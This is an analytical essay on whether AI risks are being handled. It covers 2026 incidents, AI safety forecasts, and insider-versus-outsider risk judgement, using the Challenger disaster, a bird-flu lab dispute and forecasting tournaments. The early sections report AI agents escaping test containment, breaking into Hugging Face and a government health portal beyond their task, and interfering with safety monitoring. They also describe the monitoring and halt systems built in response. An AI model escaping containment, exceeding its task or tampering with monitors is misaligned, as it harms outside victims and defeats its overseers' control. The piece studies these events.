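In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, and expected ordinary institutions to cope with its hazards. Companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as American garment makers, meatpackers and steamboat owners did, because other people suffered the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this kind of competition ends once regulation makes companies pay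 for the harm. They call deception by AI systems "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Like Pinker, they think nobody would give control of anything important to a system that took its instructions too literally. They say that a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly would soon be sent back to its designers.

In December 2025 Shah, who by then ran the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety of very advanced AI, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he still saw no compelling argument that AI systems would end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, though he found the idea plausible enough to justify a lot of work. But he had become more specific about the obstacles to making AI safe. He said a model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to speaking many languages, and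 a change that improves safety can make it worse at meeting any of the others. He said companies do care about safety but can make only a few safety changes at a time, and that outsiders would do better to think of them as apathetic. He also feared that AI might speed up technical research, including safety research, without speeding up governance.

### The agents that got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show their full capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got round the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

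In July the harm came from tests that were supposed to show how dangerous the models were. Korzekwa had warned in 2023 about this kind of accident before release, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had expected the risks to come mainly from deployment. The robot in their paperclip example causes trouble only once somebody sends it to the shop.

The incident is weaker evidence that AI systems will pursue hidden goals, because OpenAI had asked these models to hack and they went further than the testers intended. A model that goes too far in doing its task is a different problem from one that waits for a chance to pursue a hidden goal, although the difference may not matter to an outside company whose systems it breaks into.

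Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases of models reaching real organisations during evaluations.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). California also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigations. No court has yet tested these allegations.

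### Did people notice in time?

The optimists were right that small failures would come before large ones. By the end of 2026 AI agents had broken into dozens of systems without causing anything close to a catastrophe, so developers and governments had been warned. Shah was also right that researchers would catch AI systems deceiving people on a small scale. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that researchers had already observed some deception in leading models.

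How people will interpret such a warning is less certain. Shah told Wiblin he had looked into the well-known examples of models lying and scheming, and most didn't resemble the real danger, which is a competent system pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. In one Anthropic experiment, for instance, a model tried to protect the values it had learned in training from being changed, which was arguably what Anthropic had trained it to do. He may well be right about each example, but his 2019 forecast relied on people recognising early deception as a clear problem and investigating it. If experts can explain most early cases as something milder, even correctly, the warnings will do less than he expected.

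OpenAI has a mixed record of noticing problems. Most of the 19 published cases happened before the July attack on Hugging Face, so the company either missed them at the time or noticed them and did too little to prevent the attack. It admits that until then it had mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company extended its monitoring afterwards, but outside testers have since found further gaps.

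OpenAI did better in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models while it investigated.

Whoever notices a hazard also has to tell the people it affects. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to the magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. The three-month delay did little damage in this case, but if the agent had been copying itself from one hospital network to the next, the government would have missed its best chance to stop it.

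California alleges that OpenAI left many more incidents undisclosed. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), the suit alleges that the company disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, or 35% at most. OpenAI now lets employees flag incidents for possible disclosure, but disagreements go to the company's own Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI still decides what to disclose.

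Narayanan and Kapoor ask in their essay why competition made self-driving cars safer but not social media. Waymo, the most cautious of the four car companies they discuss, took the lead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think the two industries differ partly because everyone can see whose car hit a pedestrian, whereas researchers still argue about what social media does to its users. A break-in by an AI agent could resemble either case. Blame is fairly clear once people know which company's agent was responsible, but the victim may not find out unless the developer admits it.

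### Did companies want to fix it?

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is good evidence on the question Bergal wanted studied. The response was expensive, and OpenAI undertook it when it could have been finishing its next product. Straight after the attack, it stopped its most advanced models from working in its research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August. Heath (2026) reported at the time, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

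A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed the escape in September and covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models. The two pauses total less than four weeks, which is short for a company whose products take many months to develop, but no law required either.

The new monitoring is an ongoing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models in research, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for it.

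OpenAI had also planned some of its response in advance. Its Preparedness Framework, in place since 2023, sets out how dangerous a model's abilities can become before the company must add safeguards. On 7 August staff concluded that a new model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and the company immediately tightened its rules for using it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. A Critical rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. This is the kind of handling the optimists predicted, because the company had written the rule years before it needed it.

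Then OpenAI released Astra. By 11 September, so many people were using it that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 service (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI had added safeguards before the release, and it later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. Still, OpenAI wanted to sell its models as well as make them safe, and in about a month it had gone from pausing training to running short of computers for its customers.

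Other developers did not join in. Anthropic said it had no need to slow down. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, but agreement looked hard to reach. Biologists agreed to such a pause in 1974, but they had much less money at stake.

Gleave's forecast fits all this better than Shah's does. OpenAI made its most burdensome changes after its models had broken into another company, and a cautious engineer might have wanted many of them from the start, such as isolating test systems from the internet or watching every run in which a powerful model uses tools. Shah's later description also fits. If companies can make only a few safety changes at a time, managers will choose them in response to incidents that frighten them.

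### Staff, money and grades

It is harder to say how much effort companies make when nothing has just gone wrong, because they seldom publish comparable figures for safety staff or budgets. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. That is many more than the roughly one hundred Ben Garfinkel mentioned in 2018, but still few relative to an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

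Shah told Wiblin that his team at DeepMind knows what it needs to do, and that the main difficulty is getting it into Gemini without breaking something else. He therefore wants more people who will do the obvious thing and see it through, and fewer who want to work out the ideal solution and write a paper about it. This partly supports the handling argument's claim that extra research adds little, at least at DeepMind and for the faults of present models. It also means that a remedy can exist for some time before anyone uses it, as happened with standard hose couplings.

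In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for AI safety. It said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. It dissolved the team responsible within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. The 20% that OpenAI now spends on monitoring is a share of the cost of the work being monitored, and it pays for catching bad behaviour in today's models. But OpenAI is actually spending this money, probably because somebody has now been hacked, which had not happened in 2023.

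Another reason Shah opposes firm commitments is that researchers change their minds about what is safe. A few years ago, many wanted to train models on a lot of writing about AI safety so that the models could help with the research. Many now want to remove it from the training data, because it might teach a model to act like the villain in the text or reveal which safeguards to expect. A company that had committed to including it would now be bound to do the wrong thing. Shah would rather have outside experts oversee the companies. But a company can also use changing science as an excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell when it is doing so.

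Outside experts grade AI developers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. In 2025, no developer scored above a C+ overall or above a D for planning against existential risk. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is not neutral, and the grades predate the changes OpenAI made in 2026. Even allowing for possible bias, a D is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers had the largest risk under control.

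### What governments did

Barnett was right that governments would not ignore AI. California has SB 53, and the European Union has a code of practice. In a document published on 28 May 2026, OpenAI explained how it meets the requirements of both and said that some of its internal practices go further than the law (OpenAI 2026). Six months later California took the company to court. Schubert's guess about public reaction has also held up well so far, since the attack on Hugging Face was still leading to lawsuits and new safety measures four months later.

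However, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, one of Barnett's main pieces of evidence, in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A government may take a hazard seriously one year and not the next, and a forecast that runs to 2035 has to hold through several elections.

The Trump administration later returned to the problem with a different approach. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. This is a success for the argument that someone will handle the risk, because officials can examine a model before the public gets it, which regulators never managed with asbestos or leaded petrol.

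The legal basis is much weaker. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what may go to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published by Lawfare in October, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported that in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

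A government that can force a company to withdraw a model within days is clearly willing to act. But if companies don't know what officials are testing for, they can't design their models to pass, and nobody outside can judge whether the tests are any good. A court might also decide that export controls don't cover this use, and the arrangement would then depend on the companies' consent. Barnett said in 2023 that he worried less about governments doing nothing than about hasty rules based on a poor understanding of the risks, and this part of his forecast looks the strongest.

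OpenAI has asked for more regulation. It wants governments to set security requirements for companies that build and run advanced models, and to combine agreements between developers with official measures that change their incentives. This request is hard to reconcile with the belief that developers will handle everything if left alone, even if OpenAI's motive is to get rules that smaller rivals will struggle to meet.

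### Have the remedies worked?

Shah predicted that researchers would fix the cause of a failure, not merely hide the symptom. OpenAI sorts its safeguards into three kinds. Monitoring detects bad behaviour, security limits what a model can access, and alignment makes the model less likely to misbehave. Only alignment addresses the cause, but the measures OpenAI has described most precisely are for monitoring and security.

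Those measures have improved quickly. In August, staff had half an hour to show that the most serious kind of monitor alert was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. By November, the work paused automatically if a model reached the internet. OpenAI has also built Control Room, which its *Safety* page dates to 9 November. Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and the most advanced research models stop automatically if it breaks down. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published nine days later, sets out separate safeguards for research, employee use and public release, and a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

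OpenAI has made less progress with alignment. In August it said it was training models to be more honest about their actions and to exploit fewer loopholes in the way it rewards them. But ABC News reported that on 20 October the company described two more cases, both recent, in which agents had interfered with its safety monitoring. OpenAI said that the agents might only have been too persistent in carrying out their instructions, and that it had no satisfying explanation. Without one, it may be able to contain the behaviour, but it can't claim to have removed the cause.

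Containment differs from a patch because a developer who builds a halt system assumes that something will go wrong again, rather than hoping that the fault has gone. Shah told Wiblin that in the medium term his team at Google DeepMind would probably argue that Gemini is safe by pointing to the controls around it, at least for misaligned goals and use inside the company. This is sensible engineering, but it is a more modest hope than the one he described in 2019. Containment has to keep improving as the models do, because a more capable model is better at finding ways out.

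OpenAI has not claimed that its safety work is finished or that its isolated test systems are impossible to breach. On 28 September it said that companies should produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases like those in aviation, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls that "an aspirational north star" because, it says, each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody had planned for. An aspirational safety case would not be enough for an airline, though airlines also have decades of accident reports to draw on.

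How well the forecasts have done therefore depends on the step. People noticed the hazard while it was still small, although the developers noticed late and told others later. Some companies and governments clearly wanted to fix it, and spent money or political effort to do so, mostly after something had gone wrong. Success is the weakest of the three. Models have kept misbehaving since the first round of repairs, and the best that can be said is that the escape in September was smaller than the one in July and that the company caught it quickly. (Many employees of the leading developers are privately less confident than their employers.)

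None of this refutes Shah's 90% estimate, because a forecast about extinction is hard to check. If he was right, 2026 should have brought small failures followed by costly repairs. A pessimist could have predicted the same events, but would add that the repairs work only while people can still see what the models are doing and switch them off. To distinguish the two views, we would need to know whether repairs made on weaker models still work on stronger ones. Shah expects capabilities to rise fairly smoothly, but he told Wiblin that a model's tendency to do bad things could change a good deal from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects.

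Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their views a little. In November 2026 they published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with Rishi Bommasani. They still expect slow change by people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. But they now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this will end in superintelligence. They want institutions to reform, and they call society's resilience, its ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In 2025 they had counted on such defences, including better protected computer networks, to guard against both criminals and misbehaving AI. If those defences are the most neglected, then even people who see AI as a normal technology don't believe that someone is already handling its risks.

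## Do people inside a technology judge its risks better than people outside?

People who work for AI developers know things about the models that outsiders can't find out, but their salaries and shares depend on those models doing well. This matters to the handling argument because those who call a hazard manageable are often building the technology that creates it. LeCun, Altman, Pichai and Shah all held senior jobs at large AI developers when they made the hopeful forecasts described above, except for Shah's first forecast.

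Insiders build or run a technology, and outsiders judge it without doing so. Despite its name, the outside view is a method that either can use. A new rocket's designer can take the outside view as well as a stranger can, by setting the drawings aside and counting how many earlier rockets blew up.

### What pushes the estimates around

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | They know of faults and safeguards that nobody has published. | They miss both, but may know more about how similar technologies turned out. |
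| Stake | Salary, shares and pride mostly push their estimates down. | Critics may want readers, grants or votes, which pushes estimates up. Customers who want the product may prefer not to hear about the danger. |
| Habituation | Every day without an accident makes a known fault feel safer. | A new hazard seems frightening until it drops out of the news. |
| Self-selection | Worried people move into safety work or resign, and the others go on building. | People who find a technology alarming write about it, and the others write about something else. |

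Self-selection is easy to overlook because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or careless. Suppose 1,000 engineers work on a technology, and 900 put the risk of disaster at 1% while 100 put it at 20%. Half of the worried engineers then move into safety work, along with 18 of the others. The average estimate is now 15% among the safety staff and 2% among those still building the technology. A reporter who interviews the safety staff will come away alarmed, although nobody has changed their mind and the average of all 1,000 is still 2.9%.

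### The Space Shuttle

When NASA first launched the Space Shuttle in April 1981, it assured the public that the shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who had never worked on the shuttle, joined the commission that investigated the accident.

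Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, according to Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

Both groups were insiders, so the thousandfold gap between them can't come from a difference between insiders and outsiders. Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied almost as much. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's own engineers said 1 in 300, and their managers again said 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought that 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The company that sold the engines was therefore more confident than the engineers who had to use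 them, and the adviser with the least to lose was the most worried. (The adviser may have been too gloomy. In 135 flights the main engines never destroyed a shuttle, and at 1 in 100 there was only about a one in four chance of that.)

Feynman suggested that the managers either gave their figure to assure the government of NASA's success and keep the money coming, or sincerely believed it, in which case they hardly talked to their own engineers. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against flying because cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. After NASA objected, a senior manager at Thiokol told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The head of engineering had advised against the launch a few hours earlier and had learned nothing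 new since, but he changed his recommendation, and *Challenger* flew.

People had already become used to O-ring damage, which weakened their judgement of the risk. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings, but it had done so on several earlier flights. On one flight it burned a third of the way through a ring, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a beam in a new bridge that cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge still stands but has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't meant to crack. He also noticed that NASA's criteria for certifying a shuttle to fly tended to loosen, because officials took each safe return as evidence that the same risk was acceptable next time.

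The range safety officer, whose job included destroying rockets that went off course, had taken the outside view by looking at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They were treating their intention to be careful as evidence of how well that care would work.

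The shuttle flew 135 times before it was retired in 2011. NASA lost two of the vehicles and 14 people, a rate of about one vehicle per 68 flights. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 had been correct throughout, the chance of losing two or more vehicles would have been 39%. On the managers' figure, it would have been about one in a million.

But the engineers had also been too hopeful about the early flights. NASA's safety office later put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was *Challenger*'s final flight, as collectSPACE reported. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, which published this estimate, started with the risk model NASA was using after 30 years of flights and worked backwards to estimate the danger of earlier flights. On these numbers, NASA had only about a 7% chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger*'s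 last without a loss. Either NASA was lucky, or the retrospective figures are somewhat too high. The figures also include faults discovered only because of the two accidents, so the engineers of 1986 could hardly have matched them.

NASA's official estimate had become more realistic by the time *Columbia* broke up in February 2003. It put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 145 per flight (Scientific American's *Editor's Commentary*), which implies a better than even chance of at least one loss in the 113 flights to that point. But managers had become used to a new fault. Pieces of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle on many earlier launches without destroying it, so they treated the foam as a maintenance problem. On *Columbia*'s last launch, a piece of foam broke a hole in the wing.

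Feynman was an outsider with no special knowledge of rockets. He got a better estimate than the managers' by asking the insiders who worked with the hardware. He later described asking some of them, with their manager in the room, to write their estimates on paper instead of saying them aloud.

### Bird flu in Rotterdam

Space shuttles flew often enough for their accident record to settle the disagreement about their risk. Pandemics that start in a laboratory are so rare, if any has happened at all, that two groups of experts can give probabilities that differ by a factor of millions.

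In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died. In January 2012 Fouchier and 38 other flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days. They extended the pause, then ended it after a year, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts. In October 2014 the US government suspended new funding for similar experiments on flu and two other kinds of virus.

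Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, supported the suspension. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, made an illustrative calculation. American laboratories had reported four accidental infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, over 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of about 0.2% a year. Models of flu gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a worldwide outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% that a laboratory will cause a pandemic in any one year. A flu pandemic typically infects 24% to 38% of the world, and they assumed that this one would kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected. The expected toll was therefore 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory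 did this work. (They also gave the toll of a single pandemic as between 2 million and 1.4 billion, but their own inputs put the lower end at about 17 million.)

Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same accident reports and reached a very different answer:

1. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate at less than one in 70,000 worker-years.
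2. His staff worked in pairs through gloves fitted to airtight cabinets, and he assumed that this and other precautions made them at least ten times safer.
3. Vaccination would prevent 65% of the remaining infections.
4. Prompt treatment with an antiviral drug would prevent 80% of those still left. With ten staff, he now expected less than one infection every million years.
5. A vaccinated and treated worker would give off about 100 times less virus.
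6. Quarantine would cut the number of people the worker met from about 100 to one at most, a further hundredfold reduction.
7. The virus had adapted to ferrets, so he halved the chance that it would spread between people.

Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once every 33 billion years. He called this negligible, given that the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

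For a laboratory with ten staff, the two results differ by a factor of about 40 million. The chance of an infection accounts for a factor of roughly 2,000, and the chance that it spreads accounts for 20,000. The ferret adjustment contributes a factor of 2 to that 20,000, and the reductions in steps 5 and 6 contribute a factor of 100 each. Without those two reductions, the results would differ by a factor of about 4,000.

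Both reductions depend heavily on somebody noticing the accident. In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that in several past accidents nobody had noticed the infection before it spread. They thought a vaccine and antiviral together would reduce infectiousness by a factor of five to eight, even if people took them in time. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless, so the people who received it had no reason to wear special equipment or go into quarantine.

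Suppose that treatment and quarantine together cut the chance of spread by a factor of 10,000 when staff notice an infection, but do nothing when they miss it. If staff miss one infection in ten, the overall reduction is only about tenfold. Stricter quarantine would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from infections that nobody notices. Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards as if they failed independently, although a single unnoticed accident could defeat several of them at once.

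Fouchier's first step was also too optimistic. The absence of viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044. By the usual rule of thumb for when no events have been observed, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15% a year, which is hardly lower than the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. They added that the existing rate already reflected vaccines and drugs for many of the germs involved, so Fouchier was counting some of the protection twice.

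Their last objection applies to any very small estimate of risk. When a calculation produces a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be much larger. If Fouchier's model is right, the yearly risk is at most about 3 in 100 billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the bottom of his critics' range. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10 million, more than 3,000 times his figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

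Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate had weaknesses too. They used accidents that did not involve viruses to predict accidents with a virus. They also didn't adjust their numbers for extra precautions like those in Rotterdam, although they acknowledged that these might lower the true risk. But even if their figures are a hundred times too high, the expected toll is still 20 to 14,000 deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier was right that natural flu is more likely to cause the next pandemic, since natural pandemics have arrived about every 30 years. That is reassuring about one laboratory, but it doesn't make the added risk negligible.

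Later research helped resolve only one of the disputed inputs. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, compared 240 estimates and found that how easily a type of flu spreads among ferrets explains 66% of the variation in how easily it spreads among people. This makes the ferret results harder to dismiss, but Fouchier had only halved his estimate of the risk to account for the difference between ferrets and people, and the hundredfold reductions needed evidence far more.

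Fouchier declared that the European Union and the US government funded his research and that he held a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted assessors without a clear personal stake. They had no experiments like his to protect, but both had already argued publicly for a moratorium, and a shift of money to safer flu research might well have helped fields like theirs. Fouchier knew much more than they did about his cabinets, his staff and the virus. But his estimate depended most on how often people fail to notice their own mistakes, and running a virology laboratory doesn't make someone an expert on that.

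### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament to see whether disagreements of this kind shrink when both sides have time to talk and an incentive to listen. The 169 participants were 89 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. From June to October they made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams, exchanged arguments with the other group and revised their forecasts. The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuading others.

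The median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI specialists put the chance of it causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds over the five months, even the most active ones.

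The specialists may have known more, but there are other possible explanations. Many specialists on AI risk study the technology without building it, so they aren't necessarily insiders. About 42% of the tournament's specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that movement gives a lot of attention to extinction risks. One commenter noted that 51% of specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the specialists who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction risks. Some participants also blamed the format, which required them to argue through written comments. One remembered often waiting more than a week for a reply and having forgotten the details by then.

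In a later collaboration, the Forecasting Research Institute tried harder to bring the sides together. It chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them discuss their differences over several weeks. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all specialists, still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

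Neither group has yet been clearly more accurate overall. Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions have been resolved, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found nearly identical scores for superforecasters and for specialists answering questions in their own fields. The specialists did better on AI. On average, they gave a 25% probability to the progress that occurred on four tests, while superforecasters gave it 10%. Superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

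But specialists also expected more progress in green technology than superforecasters did, and there their forecasts were less accurate. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50, and the median specialist $3.50. Perhaps people who work on a technology expect it to advance quickly, which makes them more accurate when it does.

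Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried people were about long-term risks such as extinction. Individual participants also did not beat two very simple versions of the outside view, predicting no change and extending the existing trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's, so combining everyone's forecasts helped much more than finding the right individual.

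The outside view is harder to apply to extinction, because the estimate depends on which cases count as similar. No earlier machine has come close to killing a tenth of humanity, which suggests a very low risk. But humans have driven many less capable species to extinction without meaning to, and someone who treats advanced AI as a similar case will estimate a much higher risk. One commenter on the tournament thought the disagreement over AI was largely about whether to rely on the outside view at all.

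By the middle of 2026, specialists and superforecasters agreed more closely than before, at least on AI's general importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports both groups' ratings of AI's expected effect on society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the gap between the groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17 points, mainly because the superforecasters raised their estimates.

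In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists, superforecasters and the public about AI disasters. In the resulting paper, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median specialist gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. For an accident or attack that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050, specialists gave 62%, superforecasters 70% and the public 35%. Superforecasters thus thought a smaller AI disaster slightly more likely than specialists did, although they had been most sceptical about a disaster of unprecedented scale.

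### Researchers, employees and the public

Several years ago, people could cite the calm of AI researchers as a reason not to worry. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker listed experts who publicly doubted that AI threatened an existential catastrophe. (The list included Stuart Russell, who objected.)

People can no longer dismiss AI risk by pointing to calm among AI researchers. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Most also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* links the survey to effective altruism and cites critics who think such questions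 distract from present harms like discrimination. Researchers who worry about extinction may also have been more likely to respond. But the bias would have to be strong to produce these results if the profession were calm. A survey reported in November 2026 also found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned want to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

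Anyone who trusted the researchers in 2018 because they knew the technology best should take their concern seriously now, though that doesn't mean their percentages are accurate. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to one of them, as Live Science reported. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the researchers' forecast and many others with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic.

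Company insiders therefore seem to have an advantage in judging how capable the technology will become, even though they profit from high expectations. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) found that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The survey measured expectations of ability rather than danger, but the two are related. If progress could only be slow or rapid, and the institute's panel was right about the risk in each case, someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at about 4%. Someone who gave it a 75% chance would put the risk at about 8%.

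Employees have also spoken about the danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Paul Christiano, one of the relative optimists AI Impacts interviewed in 2019, by 2026 saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

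Hubinger's estimate is far higher than most specialists'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Hubinger can see unreleased models, and those experts made their forecasts before the break-ins of July. But people who expect a disaster are also more likely to spend their careers trying to prevent it, so self-selection probably explains some of the difference. That explanation is weaker for Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, although people who resign in protest are a selected group too.

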